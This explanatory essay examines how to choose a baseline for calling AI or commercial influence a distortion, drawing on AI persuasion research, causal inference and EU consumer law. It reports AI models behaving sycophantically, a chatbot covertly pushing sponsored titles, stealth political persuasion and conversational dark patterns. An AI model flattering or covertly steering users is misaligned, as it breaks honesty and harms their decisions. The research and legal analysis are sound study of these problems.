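# Choosing the baseline against which AI influence counts as distortion

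## Why does calling an influence a distortion require a baseline?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are programs that answer questions and carry out tasks in ordinary conversation. They run on large language models, which learn from huge amounts of text how to write more of it. By 2026 ChatGPT alone had a billion weekly users, and people ask these programs about money, job hunting, medicine and the law, as Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) note in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. The advice changes what people believe and buy, which is mostly why they ask for it. But when an assistant flatters its users or pushes a sponsor's product, lawyers and researchers start to speak of distortion or manipulation.

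Calling an influence a distortion means comparing the choice a person made with a baseline, which is the choice that person, or someone else, would have made in different circumstances. Two people can agree on everything an assistant did and still disagree about whether it distorted anything, because they have different baselines in mind.

### A laptop warranty

Suppose a shop offers an extended warranty to 100 people who are buying laptops. Left to themselves, 30 would buy the warranty. If all 100 knew and understood the relevant facts (how often these laptops fail, what a repair costs, and what cover comes free), 12 would buy it. In fact, each of them first discusses it with an AI assistant, and 20 buy it.

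Whether the assistant distorted their choices depends on the baseline. One baseline is the undisturbed choice, which is what each person would have done without the assistant. Sales fell from 30 to 20, so the assistant changed the choices of at least 10 people. Another baseline is the informed choice, which is what each person would have done knowing the facts. Against that baseline, the assistant seems to have helped, though how much depends on who bought as well as how many. Suppose that 12 people would buy if informed, and that 11 of them buy without the assistant and 10 buy after talking to it.

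| Condition | Buyers | Of the 12 informed buyers, how many buy | Wrong purchases | Missed purchases | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaided | 30 | 11 | 19 | 1 | 20 |
| With the assistant | 20 | 10 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| Fully informed | 12 | 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A wrong purchase is one the shopper would not have made if informed, and a missed purchase is one the shopper would have made if informed but didn't. Together, these errors fall from 20 to 12. Subtracting the sales totals would suggest 18 and 8, because each missed purchase cancels a wrong one. So the assistant moved at least 10 people away from their undisturbed choice and brought the group closer to its informed one. But at least one shopper who would rightly have bought the warranty unaided now goes without it.

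A lawyer might disregard all 100 shoppers, because EU consumer law relies heavily on a notional "average consumer" who is reasonably well informed, observant and circumspect. If this consumer would turn the warranty down with or without the assistant, there is no distortion by this standard, however many real shoppers changed their minds.

### Reference person, comparison condition, threshold

Anyone who calls an influence a distortion has decided, knowingly or not, whose choice to compare against, what situation that choice comes from, and how big a difference matters.

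The reference person is the one whose choice serves as the baseline. This may be an actual individual, a population average or a hypothetical consumer. The shopper who lost her cover has a complaint about what happened to one individual. The drop from 30 sales to 20 is a fact about a population, and it would be the same if she had kept her cover and another shopper had lost theirs instead.

The comparison condition is the situation in which the reference person makes the baseline choice, such as having no assistant, a neutral web page, or full information. The reference person and the comparison condition together make up the baseline. A real shopping experiment shows how much the condition can matter. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) secretly marked a random fifth of the titles in a real catalogue as sponsored, then had about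 2,000 frequent e-book readers pick a title. When readers used an ordinary search page that ranked sponsored titles high, 22.4% chose one. The figure was 26.8% with a chatbot that showed sponsored titles first but described them neutrally, and 61.2% with a chatbot instructed to persuade.

The chatbot's influence was about 41 percentage points when measured against picking at random, 39 against the search page and 34 against the neutral chatbot. Only the comparison with the neutral chatbot isolates the effect of persuasion, because the two chatbots otherwise worked alike.

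Salvi and colleagues also partly tested what readers would choose if they were informed. They let readers keep the book or take a dollar instead, then revealed which titles had sponsors and let them decide again. Among readers who had talked to a persuading chatbot, the share keeping the book fell by about five percentage points. That is a much smaller number, but it measures something narrower, because readers could only trade the book for a dollar, not for whatever they would have picked had they known about the sponsorship from the start.

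The threshold is the smallest difference that counts. The warranty assistant's effect on sales counts if the threshold is 5 sales per 100 shoppers, but not if it is 15. EU consumer law sets this threshold with the word "appreciably" in its definition of material distortion.

Experimenters often don't say how large a shift must be to matter, and a test of statistical significance can't settle this, because a large enough sample will make even a trivial shift significant. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, gave some of their 3,160 participants an assistant that quietly argued against their opinion of universal basic income, a regular state payment to everyone, whenever the subject could come up naturally. After eight weeks, attitudes had moved by 0.034 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely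 people's answers spread). A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36. In a hypothetical referendum, these effects would amount to 1 and 21 percentage points, and the experimenters could not distinguish the 1-point effect from zero. "Little effect" fairly describes the result for the typical participant, but a 1-point shift, if real, could matter in a very close referendum.

### Baselines inside the usual definitions

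Philosophers have had a similar debate about coercion. Robert Nozick's 1969 account, summarised in *Coercive Wage Offers*, treats a proposal as a threat rather than an offer if it attaches consequences that are worse for the recipient than the "normal and expected course of events". Suppose an owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip tomorrow's beating in return for an extra task. This is an offer if the baseline is the normal course of events, in which the beating happens, but a threat if the baseline is how the owner ought to behave. Nozick let the recipient's preference decide between the two baselines, and critics objected to that too.

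The vocabulary of research on AI influence also has baselines built into it, and they are easy to miss. A dark pattern is an interface design that steers users towards choices that serve the operator, by deceiving, pressuring or obstructing them. One example is a subscription that takes one click to start and a phone call to cancel. *Investigating the Impact of Dark Patterns on LLM-Based Web Agents* (2025) describes a pop-up that tricks users into granting permissions they would otherwise refuse. The baseline in that case is the choice users would have made undisturbed. The paper also includes "sneaking", which means hiding or delaying important information so that users do something they would likely object to. The baseline for sneaking is closer to an informed choice.

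*The Siren Song of LLMs* (2025) extends the term "dark patterns" from screens to conversation, covering strategies that steer users towards beliefs, decisions or behaviours they "might not otherwise adopt". "Otherwise" implies a baseline, which could be no chatbot, an honest chatbot or a search engine. Some tests measure only how models behave, without checking what users go on to do. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), one such benchmark, DarkBench, found dark patterns in roughly half of conversations across 14 models.

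Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user beyond what the facts support. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) describe it as excessive agreement or flattery, and calling agreement excessive requires a standard for how much is appropriate. They used human behaviour as their standard and found that the 11 models they tested affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did. Researchers have not settled on one standard. For *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) surveyed 106 experts, of whom 94.3% agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, but the experts disagreed substantially about which behaviours qualify.

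A persuasion evaluation tests how much an AI model changes people's beliefs or behaviour. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), people rated their agreement with political statements before and after talking to a model instructed to persuade them. The researchers measured the persuasive effect as the difference in average final opinion between these people and a control group that had no persuasive conversation. The baseline is explicit here because the researchers had to set up the control group and decide what its members would do instead.

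The review criteria in *Who's in Charge?* (2026), a study of real conversations with AI models, include two kinds of distortion. In "reality distortion", the AI gives inaccurate information or fails to challenge it. In "value judgment distortion", the AI gives confident moral verdicts instead of helping users clarify their own values. The baseline for the first is the facts, while the baseline for the second is presumably the judgment users would have reached through their own reflection, which is much harder to determine.

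### What experiments can recover

Let Yᵢ(f) be the choice person i makes under condition f, with 1 for buying the warranty and 0 for not buying it. The conditions are u (unaided), a (with the assistant) and k (knowing the facts). The assistant's effect on person i is Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(u) relative to the undisturbed choice and Yᵢ(a) − Yᵢ(k) relative to the informed choice. Averaged over the 100 shoppers, the first is −0.10 and the second is +0.08. The signs differ even though the purchases made with the assistant are the same in both calculations, so "the effect of the assistant" is undefined until the comparison condition is specified.

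We cannot observe both terms for the same person. When a shopper consults the assistant, we observe Yᵢ(a) but not the choice she would have made on that occasion without it, which economists and statisticians call a counterfactual. *The Econometrics of Randomized Experiments* (2016) quotes the statistician Paul Holland's name for this inability to observe both, the "fundamental problem of causal inference". Asking her to decide again without the assistant does not help, because she has already heard its advice.

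Researchers can recover an average over many people if chance decides who gets which condition. Suppose a coin toss sends each of several thousand shoppers to the assistant or to the till. The toss is unrelated to what any shopper would do under either condition, so the two groups are alike except for chance differences. The share of unaided shoppers who buy then estimates the share of all shoppers who would buy unaided, and likewise for the assisted group. The difference between the shares estimates the average effect. *Causal inference for data centric engineering* (2022) states formally that random assignment makes the treatment independent of the potential outcomes, which is enough to identify averages even though one of each person's two potential outcomes is always missing.

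Self-selection makes it unreliable to compare people who asked an assistant with people who didn't. For example, people who ask about a warranty may be the ones who already doubted it. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) illustrates this with two imaginary doctors and a treatment that does harm on average. The "perfect doctor" knows how the treatment would affect each patient and treats only those it will not hurt, so the treated patients are a hand-picked group. The "clueless doctor" decides by flipping a coin, and the difference in outcomes between that doctor's treated and untreated patients is close to the true average effect.

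An average can hide effects on individuals, though. Kallus (2022), in *What's the Harm?*, considers a website where the click rate is 50% under both version A and version B, so the average effect of switching versions is zero. The switch may have affected nobody, or it may have turned every clicker into a non-clicker and every non-clicker into a clicker. No amount of this kind of data can distinguish between the two possibilities, though it can set limits on how many users were affected.

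For yes-or-no choices the limits are simple. In the warranty case, at least 10 people must have dropped the purchase, and at most 30 can have, since only 30 would have bought the warranty unaided. Up to 20 others bought it who would not have done so unaided. In all, between 10 and 50 people changed their choice. Kallus also shows that knowing more about individuals narrows the range. If the 12 informed buyers and the other 88 people are treated separately, at most 3 of the 12 and 29 of the 88 can have switched, which lowers the maximum from 50 to 32 and leaves the minimum at 10.

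In practice, opposite effects can average out to almost zero. Conlon and Schwardmann asked about 1,500 people which way they were leaning on a range of decisions, such as how much to invest or how much to give to a stranger. Some then decided alone, and others talked to a chatbot first. The chat lowered the choices of people who leaned towards a high number by 0.113 standard deviations and raised the choices of people who leaned low by 0.103. The two groups were similar in size in most tasks, so pooling them would have shown almost no average effect.

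The chatbot was also sycophantic, in that 62% of the considerations it raised favoured the user's initial leaning. Even so, people who talked to it became somewhat more accurate on tasks with a correct answer, by 0.12 standard deviations. As in the warranty case, but here with real people, the influence moved them away from the choice they would have made undisturbed and closer to the right one. The figures for the two camps are averages, though, so some participants may have moved against their camp's trend.

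Velez and colleagues faced the same risk that opposite shifts would cancel out, because their assistant argued for basic income with some people and against it with others. They counted each person's movement as positive if it was towards the side the assistant took. This works when the experimenter knows in advance which way the influence pushes. When an assistant simply answers questions, there may be no such direction.

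Error counts are harder to obtain than sales figures. Three randomly assigned groups, one unaided, one with the assistant and one fully informed, would yield only totals of 30, 20 and 12 buyers per hundred. Those totals are compatible with anything from 18 to 42 errors unaided and from 8 to 32 with the assistant, so they do not establish that the assistant reduced errors. Researchers would have to estimate who would buy if fully informed, which can be stipulated in an invented case, and they would first need a way to make people fully informed.

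### An open problem in research on AI manipulation

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, listed the choice of baseline among the practical challenges of testing whether an AI system manipulates people. They rated its difficulty as high for every kind of study that involves real users. They reasoned that any contact with a system will probably change a person, and that it would be wrong to hold the system responsible for all of that change, because some of it is welcome or the person's own doing. They wrote that the challenge of measuring the part the user did not choose "has no obvious solution". The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still describes researchers as disagreeing about how to tell harmful manipulation from legitimate influence.

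The simplest baseline is the person's state before contact with the system began. Carroll and colleagues point out that people change anyway, and often for the better, as when a news feed keeps its readers up to date. A more careful approach is to estimate how the person would have changed without the system. This requires judging whether those "natural shifts" are a good standard, because some people would have become more polarised on their own. The preferences used to make the estimate may also have been shaped by earlier use of the system.

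The phrase "without the system" is also ambiguous. For a social media feed, Carroll and colleagues ask whether it means random posts, posts in date order, a competitor's feed or no platform at all. Without the assistant, the laptop shopper might have used a search engine, read the shop's own sales page, called a brother-in-law who repairs computers or opened a rival company's assistant, and there is no reason to expect each of these to lead to 30 sales in a hundred.

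## What does European consumer law compare a consumer's decision with?

Since 2005, EU consumer law has compared a consumer's decision with the one they would have made otherwise, and its wording settles part of what researchers still argue about. The European Parliament and Council's *Unfair Commercial Practices Directive* (2005) governs how businesses promote, sell and supply things to consumers. Under Article 2(e), material distortion means using a commercial practice to "appreciably impair the consumer's ability to make an ...", and thereby causing a transactional decision "that he would not have taken otherwise". This consumer is usually the notional average consumer, not a real buyer.

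A transactional decision is one about whether, how and on what terms to buy, pay for, keep or dispose of a product, or to exercise a contractual right over it, including a decision not to act.

### Two limbs and a "thereby"

The informed-decision part of this test requires that the practice appreciably impair the consumer's ability to decide. The undisturbed-choice part requires that the consumer's decision differ from the one they would otherwise have taken. The word "thereby" joins the two parts, so the impairment must have caused the different decision.

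The undisturbed-choice limb alone would outlaw much ordinary commerce. If the laptop shop halves the price of its warranty and 15 more people buy it, those 15 have taken a decision they would not otherwise have taken, but nobody has impaired their judgment. The Directive's preamble expressly allows incentives, product placement and brand differentiation that influence people without impairing their ability to make an informed decision.

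The informed-decision limb on its own would cover deceptions that don't change the consumer's decision. Suppose the shop claims that a typical repair costs €600 when it costs €200. One customer is buying for a clumsy teenager and would take the warranty if repairs cost more than €50. The shop has misled her about something she needs to know, but she buys the warranty, as she would have if it had told her the truth.

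Both things can also happen without one causing the other. For example, the shop might hide an exclusion for spilled drinks in the same week as it halves the price. If a shopper buys because of the lower price, and would still have bought had she known about the exclusion, her case meets both limbs but not the "thereby", because the hidden exclusion didn't cause her to buy.

### Otherwise than what?

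The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), which has the final say on what EU law means, briefly explained "otherwise" in *Trento Sviluppo v AGCM* (2013). It described a misleading practice as one likely to cause a decision that the consumer would not have taken "in the absence of such a practice". The baseline is therefore the choice the consumer would have made in the same situation without the practice. The word "informed" limits the ways in which a trader can be at fault, but it does not generally change the baseline to what a fully informed consumer would have done.

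In the warranty case, the gap between the 30 unaided buyers and the 12 informed ones is not a distortion if the shop did nothing to cause the shoppers' ignorance and had no duty to correct it. Suppose a rival insurer falsely tells the shoppers that the warranty excludes batteries, and 10 of the 30 drop it. The insurer has distorted their behaviour if the average consumer would react as they did, even though most of them may well be better off.

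"In the absence of such a practice" is still ambiguous when the practice is a false statement, because the trader could have said nothing or told the truth. Suppose a sign in a shop says that one in five of its laptops fails within a year, when the true figure is one in fifty. A shopper reads the sign and buys the warranty. With no sign, she would have guessed one in three and bought it anyway, so the sign did not change her decision compared with silence. But if the sign had given the true figure, she would not have bought the warranty.

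The Court's phrase fits a comparison with silence a little better than a comparison with the truth. The preamble supports a comparison with the truth, since it describes misleading practices as ones that prevent an "informed and thus efficient choice". The two comparisons will give the same result in most cases, which may be why the wording remains.

### How the test enters the specific rules

The Directive has a general prohibition in Article 5 and more detailed rules on misleading and aggressive practices in Articles 6 to 9. All of them require an actual or likely change in the consumer's decision, but they differ in what the trader must have done to cause it.

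| Rule | What the practice does | Word for how much |
|---|---|---|
| General prohibition, Article 5(2) | Breaches professional diligence and impairs the ability to make an informed decision | "appreciably" |
| Misleading action, Article 6 | Gives false information or deceives | none |
| Misleading omission, Article 7 | Leaves out or obscures information the consumer needs | "material" |
| Aggressive practice, Article 8 | Impairs freedom of choice or conduct through harassment, coercion or undue influence | "significantly" |

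Professional diligence is the skill and care one may reasonably expect of a trader, in line with honest market practice or good faith. Under the general prohibition, a distortion is lawful if the trader met that standard. The rules on misleading practices have no separate diligence condition. According to the summary in IPPT's *Unfair commercial practices*, the CJEU confirmed this in a 2015 case involving the telecoms company UPC, and also held that wrong information given to a single consumer can be a misleading practice.

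None of the words in the last column is defined numerically. "Appreciably" describes how much a practice impairs the consumer's ability to decide, not how many purchases it changes. An experimenter who finds that a practice shifted sales by 3 percentage points has therefore not yet measured what the legal threshold applies to.

The law comes closest to using an informed choice as its baseline when the practice is an omission. Without the omission, the trader would have disclosed the missing fact, so the undisturbed choice is that of a consumer who knows it. But she doesn't have to know everything. For an invitation to purchase, meaning an advert or offer with enough detail to buy from, Article 7(4) lists the information that counts as material, including the product's main characteristics, the full price, the trader's identity and any right to withdraw. The shop would not have to volunteer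 how often its laptops fail unless a court treated that as a main characteristic of the warranty. So the law's informed consumer may know less than the 12 fully informed buyers.

Aggressive practices work differently because the consumer may fully understand the offer. A shopper who knows that a warranty is poor value might still sign because the salesman will not leave her kitchen. She has lost the freedom to refuse, so the natural comparison is with what she would have done if he had left. Under Article 9, courts must consider, among other things, persistence, threats and "onerous or disproportionate" barriers to ending a contract or switching to another trader. The last factor fits subscriptions that consumers can cancel only by phone.

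### The laptop that was not in the shop

*Trento Sviluppo* concerned a March 2008 leaflet in which a group of Italian supermarkets advertised reductions of up to 50%. The products on offer included a laptop. A consumer went to the Trento branch during the promotion, found that it did not have the laptop, and complained to the Italian competition authority, which fined two companies.

On appeal, Italy's Council of State was unsure whether a false or deceptive claim was enough by itself, because the Italian translation of Article 6(1) differs from the English. The English text covers false information and deception that "in either case" change the consumer's decision, so this effect is an extra condition. The Italian text has "e in ogni caso", roughly "and in any case", which could introduce a separate ground.

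The CJEU relied on the structure of the law, because no single language version can decide the matter. Misleading practices are one kind of unfair practice, and unfair practices must be capable of distorting behaviour. A false claim therefore breaks Article 6 only if it is also likely to cause the average consumer to take a decision he would not otherwise have taken.

The man had not bought the laptop, but the judges held that "transactional decision" covers any decision directly related to the decision whether to buy, in particular the decision to enter the shop.

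This greatly widens the test. A researcher who counted laptop sales would have found none caused by the leaflet, but might have found many shop visits that were. Traders often need only a small first step from the consumer, and it is far more plausible that a misleading advert changed who entered the shop than who bought something.

### A price in two parts

A trader can also distort a decision while disclosing every fact. Canal Digital Danmark sold television subscriptions with one charge every month and another every six months, and the dispute was about advertising that made the monthly charge prominent. If a subscription cost €15 a month plus €60 every six months, for example, a viewer who noticed only the monthly charge would underestimate the true cost of €25 a month by 40%.

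According to IPPT's *Dividing subscription fees into monthly and six-monthly components* (2016), the CJEU ruled that splitting a price and highlighting one part is a misleading action if it is likely to give average consumers the false impression that the price is good and to change their decision. The national court must check both conditions. Highlighting the monthly charge while omitting the six-monthly charge, or showing it less conspicuously, can also be a misleading omission if it changes their decision.

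A court judging an omission must consider how much time or space the medium gave the advertiser, and whether the information was available elsewhere. The shortness of a television commercial does not excuse a misleading action.

The Court added that a trader who supplies everything on the Article 7(4) list may still mislead consumers. In such a case, the useful comparison is between the lopsided advert and one that gives both charges due weight. Comparing consumers who had access to the figures with those who did not would not reveal the problem, because everyone had access.

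### What a regulator has to prove

Article 5 covers practices that are "likely to" distort a buyer's behaviour as well as those that do, and the rules on misleading and aggressive practices have similar wording. This mostly removes the need to show what the buyer would have done without the practice, which the word "causing" in Article 2(e)'s definition seems to require.

Article 11 also requires that courts and authorities be able to stop an unfair practice without proof of actual loss or that the trader was careless or meant any harm. They can also prohibit a practice that is about to start. In that case there are no buyers yet, whether influenced by it or not, so the comparison has to be a prediction.

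This means a court doesn't have to know what any real person would have chosen without the practice. A judge decides how the average consumer would typically react, which according to the preamble is "not a statistical test". The court doesn't need a randomised experiment, though nothing in the Directive prevents it from taking one into account. The drawback is that the finding depends heavily on the judge's assumptions about consumers. If a shopper wants compensation for herself, rather than an order against the shop, she will probably have to show that the practice harmed her, which again depends on what she would have chosen without it.

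### Rules that need no effect

The EU's legislators made the prediction in advance for some practices. Annex I of the Directive blacklists practices that are unfair in all circumstances. These are the only practices that a court can condemn without a case-by-case assessment. The European Audiovisual Observatory quotes one entry, which covers giving consumers the false impression that they have won a prize when there is none, or when they must pay to claim it. Another covers rushing people into a decision by falsely stating that an offer is available only for a very limited time.

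A trader who sends out fake prize letters breaks the law even if every recipient throws the letter away. This makes the rule easy to enforce and easy for businesses to follow. But a breach is not evidence that anyone's choice changed, so counting blacklisted practices does not show how many decisions were distorted.

The UK moved in the same direction when its Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 replaced the national rules based on the Directive. Most of the new rules on unfair practices still require a likely effect on the average consumer's decision, but leaving material information out of an invitation to purchase is now unfair in itself. If an online shop leaves a compulsory fee out of a laptop's advertised price, the authorities no longer have to argue about whether the average consumer would have clicked away had the fee been included.

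That is close to using the informed-decision limb alone. The law still needs a standard for what a buyer ought to know, which the list of material information supplies, but it compares the advert with that list without considering the buyer's decision.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

On 11 November 2026 the European Commission, which drafts EU legislation, proposed to repeal the Directive and replace it with the *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), a regulation that would apply directly in every member state. The European Parliament and the Council, where national governments sit, must still negotiate the text, and the Directive applies in the meantime. Busch, Eßmeyer and colleagues (2026) report in *Digitalregeln* that the planned timetable would make the whole act binding by 2030 at the latest.

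The Commission argues that 27 national versions of the Directive have led to diverging interpretations, and that it can take over enforcement in certain cases only if the rules apply directly. It also points out that the Directive's framework predates the attention economy, influencer marketing and in-app purchases. The general prohibition, the rules on misleading and aggressive practices and the existing blacklist would all carry over in substance, so the same test would still apply after the Directive is replaced.

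Article 10(1) would add a new rule for online interfaces. Traders could not design, organise or operate one "in a manner that is likely to deceive or manipulate consumers" or "otherwise materially distort the economic behaviour of consumers", as quoted in the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026).

What a regulator must prove depends on how "otherwise" is read. It may imply that deceiving and manipulating are themselves ways of materially distorting behaviour, in which case a regulator would always have to show a likely change of decision. Or it may make material distortion a separate category, in which case a manipulative screen would be unlawful even if the average consumer would have pressed the same button on an honest one. The Italian "in any case" raised much the same question, and the CJEU held that the effect requirement still applied. It could interpret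 "otherwise" the same way.

The wording closely follows Article 25 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's 2022 law on online intermediaries. But the final part of Article 25's prohibition covers interfaces that materially distort or impair users' *ability* to make free and informed decisions, and it does not mention a decision that the user would not have taken otherwise. If "materially distort the economic behaviour" keeps its present definition, Article 10(1) would make such a decision part of the test, so a breach would be harder to prove on this point than a breach of Article 25.

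Article 10 would apply to far more businesses than Article 25, though, because it would bind every trader with an online interface. Article 25 binds only online platforms, such as marketplaces and social networks, and excludes any practice that the 2005 Directive or EU data protection law already covers.

How the two would fit together is not entirely clear. Busch and colleagues explain that the Digital Services Act takes precedence over the proposal where they overlap. But Article 25 does not apply to practices the Directive covers, and the Commission wants references to the Directive to become references to the new regulation. Read literally, each law gives precedence to the other. The likely solution is that a practice excluded from Article 25 does not overlap with it, but it would be better if the text made this plain.

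The proposal also relies more on rules that need no proof of effect. It would add a new part to the blacklist with ten deceptive design practices, including fake notifications, repeated attempts to make people reverse a decision and deliberately complicated ways to refuse (Domínguez de Olazábal, 2026, *The EU Promises Digital Fairness*). The Commission could add more by delegated act, a procedure for updating parts of a law without passing a new one. Only the legislature can change the list now. Article 5(4)(c) would make any breach of the new digital chapter automatically unfair, so a trader who failed to provide a required setting could not argue in its defence that nobody would have used it.

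Article 3(3) would confirm that continuing to use a service is a transactional decision. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*, treat this as a clarification that consolidates how lawyers already interpret the Directive. Even so, it extends the reasoning of *Trento Sviluppo* from the decision to enter a shop to the decision to watch another video. The baseline becomes the moment at which the user would otherwise have stopped, even if the user buys nothing. The Commission's estimate that its measures could prevent €13.7 billion of consumer detriment a year likewise includes the value of lost time.

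### Objections from both sides

Industry groups mostly object to the Digital Fairness Act on the grounds that the law already exists. Apple, Google and TikTok made this argument in the consultation before the proposal, according to the European Policy Centre's *The new EU Digital Fairness Act needs teeth*. Peters (2026) repeats it for the technology trade association CCIA in *Digital Fairness Act Overlaps With Existing EU Rules*. The Swedish employers' confederation, Svenskt Näringsliv, warns of disproportionate burdens in *Digital Fairness Act Risks Adding Unnecessary Red Tape*.

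They have a point about duplication. Before the proposal, the law firm Goodwin (2025) noted that EU laws describe dark patterns with various verbs, including "coerce", "deceive", "subvert" and "materially distort", and that this had caused some confusion. Domínguez de Olazábal, who advises the campaign group European Digital Rights, agrees that existing law often prohibits deceptive design, but replies that the practices have spread anyway because regulators had to establish unfairness through complex legal assessments. That is a good argument for the blacklist but a weaker one for Article 10(1), which may require the same kind of assessment.

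Sibony and colleagues welcome the power to update the blacklist but think it is too narrow, because the Commission could add only digital practices. They also call the act's title a misnomer, since the act would govern ordinary shops too. According to the EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, a dispute is likely over whether the Commission should be able to extend outright prohibitions at all, because EU law reserves the essential elements of legislation for the legislature.

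Domínguez de Olazábal's main complaint is about features such as autoplay and endless scrolling. Article 17 of the proposal recognises that they can encourage compulsive use, but mostly just requires companies to provide an off switch. The Commission considered turning these features off by default for everyone but rejected this, partly because it might disrupt business models and the consumer experience. In its own consultation, 58% of the respondents who wanted EU action on addictive design preferred an opt-in, though people who answer consultations are not a random sample. Domínguez de Olazábal also worries that companies will use the off switch as a defence against claims of manipulation.

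The default setting also affects the baseline. Someone who watches four more episodes with autoplay on has, in one sense, just left the settings alone. To call that a distortion, a regulator has to treat what the viewer would have chosen with autoplay off as the undisturbed choice, but the proposal leaves autoplay on by default.

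## Whose choice does the law use as its yardstick?

When an EU court decides whether a trader distorted a decision, it usually considers how a hypothetical average consumer would decide. The judge still has to choose the comparison condition, which is what that consumer would have faced instead of the trader's practice, such as silence, a true statement, or the same facts presented more evenly.

"Reasonably well informed" describes the kind of person this consumer is, not what they know about the deal, though the phrase can suggest that the law compares every decision with an informed choice. Suppose the laptop shop puts up a false notice saying that most of its customers take the warranty. A judge who imagines a shopper indifferent to what others buy will find no distortion, whatever the comparison, but one who imagines a shopper who follows the crowd must still decide whether to compare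 the shopper's choice with the one they would have made with no notice or with a truthful one.

### From six-grain eggs to raspberry tea

The legal formula comes from a dispute about eggs. The German company Gut Springenheide sold "six-grain" eggs, with a slip in each box praising the feed's effect on their quality. Food inspectors objected because the six cereals made up only 60% of the feed. Germany's Federal Administrative Court asked the CJEU whether to judge if such a description misleads by the expectations of actual consumers, which a court could discover with a survey, or by those of a notional buyer, which a court would work out for itself.

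In *Gut Springenheide* (C-210/96, 1998), the CJEU chose the notional buyer as the reference person for the whole EU and described him in the words that EU law still uses. It expected judges to decide most cases without a survey, but a judge who found the question particularly difficult could order a poll or an expert report for guidance. Each country's law would then set the percentage of consumers who had to be misled.

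The choice of the average consumer as the standard had as much to do with trade as with psychology. Emiliou (2024) explains in *Opinion of Advocate General Emiliou delivered on 25 April 2024* that the standard originated in cases where the CJEU had to weigh the risk of misleading people against the free movement of goods. If a country could ban any label that confused its least attentive shoppers, it could keep out many foreign products.

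Recital 18, in the preamble to the 2005 Directive, adopted the formula and added that courts must consider social, cultural and linguistic factors. The rule that the test is not statistical also comes from this recital. A strictly statistical test would give odd results, because a "typical" shopper either buys a warranty or doesn't. If she does whatever most shoppers do, a practice that raises sales from 20 to 45 per hundred shoppers has no effect on her, while one that raises them from 45 to 55 changes her decision. Recital 18 means judges don't have to apply such a test, but it gives them little guidance on what to use instead.

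*Teekanne* (C-195/14), a 2015 case under the food-labelling rules of the time, clarified how attentive this consumer must be. A German company sold a fruit tea called "raspberry and vanilla adventure", with pictures of raspberries and vanilla flowers on the box. The tea contained no raspberry or vanilla, nor any flavouring made from them. The list of ingredients was accurate, and the CJEU had long presumed that shoppers who care about ingredients read the list. But the court held that even a correct and complete list may not dispel a false impression created by the rest of the packaging.

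The judges in effect compared the box with one that had the same list but more accurate pictures. Hinrichs and De Hert (2025), in *Case C-646/22 Compass Banca*, see the decision as a move towards a more realistic view of how consumers react.

### The loan and the insurance policy

Between January 2015 and July 2018, the Italian lender Compass Banca offered insurance to people taking out personal loans. The policies covered personal events, such as health problems, that were not necessarily connected with the loan. Customers could get the loan without the insurance, but those who took both signed the two contracts at the same time. Italy's competition authority concluded that the presentation led customers to see the loan and the policy as inseparable. It also stressed that people who apply for loans typically need money quickly.

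The authority wanted seven days between the two signatures. Compass Banca refused, calling this disproportionate. It offered instead an unconditional right to cancel the insurance without affecting the loan. It later offered to contact customers seven days after they signed to check that they still wanted the policy, and to pay the premium for that week itself. According to the Court of Justice's *Sentenza della Corte (Quinta Sezione)* (2024), the Italian text of the eventual judgment, the authority rejected these commitments in April 2019. On 27 November 2019 it found the practice aggressive and fined the bank €4.7 million.

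Both proposals gave customers a week to think, but they would not have produced the same choices. Under the authority's plan, a customer would go home with only the loan and have to act if she wanted insurance. Under the bank's plan, she would go home with both and decide whether to keep the policy. People tend to leave things as they are, so the bank's plan would probably have sold more insurance. The authority's plan also came closer to an undisturbed choice, because a customer who already had the loan would no longer fear that refusing the policy could lose it.

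The bank lost in a regional court and appealed to Italy's Council of State, which had also referred *Trento Sviluppo* to the CJEU. This time the Council of State asked whether the average consumer is still *homo economicus*, the economist's model of a perfectly rational decision-maker, or a consumer with "bounded rationality", whose attention, memory and ability to process information are limited. Such a consumer is open to framing, which means that their choice can change with how the options are presented. Hinrichs and De Hert report that no national court had asked the CJEU this before.

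In his independent, non-binding opinion on the case, Advocate General Nicholas Emiliou pointed out to the CJEU that the more rational the average consumer is assumed to be, the less any framing can distort her decision. If she were assumed to be perfectly rational, a trader could arrange the paperwork however it liked. A court's picture of the average consumer can therefore largely decide a case before anyone presents evidence.

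Emiliou rejected the perfectly rational consumer for several reasons. Recital 18 refers to the typical reaction of a typical consumer, and "reasonably" does not mean "perfectly" or even "particularly". The Italian version is milder still, since its consumer is "normally" informed. A law against distorting people's behaviour would also be unnecessary if they always acted rationally. He thought the formula mainly excludes people so careless that protecting them would be disproportionate, and he called this "quite a low minimum threshold". The average consumer may be rational when buying some things but not others, such as things people buy compulsively or under emotional stress.

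The bank argued that because the Directive protects vulnerable groups separately, everyone else must be capable of acting rationally. Emiliou replied that giving some people extra protection does not imply that the rest are invulnerable.

Emiliou's argument about the definition of material distortion is his most useful one for choosing a baseline. The Directive protects the consumer's *ability* to make an informed decision. He did not take this to mean that the average consumer would necessarily have made an informed decision without the unfair practice. So the average consumer's undisturbed choice may itself be careless.

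In its judgment of 14 November 2024, the CJEU kept the familiar definition of the average consumer and explained both halves of it, without using the terms "homo economicus" or "bounded rationality" in its own reasoning. *Who is the average consumer?* (2024) reports that "reasonably well-informed" refers to what any consumer can be presumed to know, not to facts specific to the transaction. A trader who hides a fact specific to the transaction therefore can't argue that the average consumer would have known it.

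A person can be "reasonably observant and circumspect" and still have cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in how people judge and choose. But the mere risk of a bias is not enough, because it must be "duly established" that, in the particular circumstances, the practice affects a reasonably informed and careful person enough to materially distort their behaviour.

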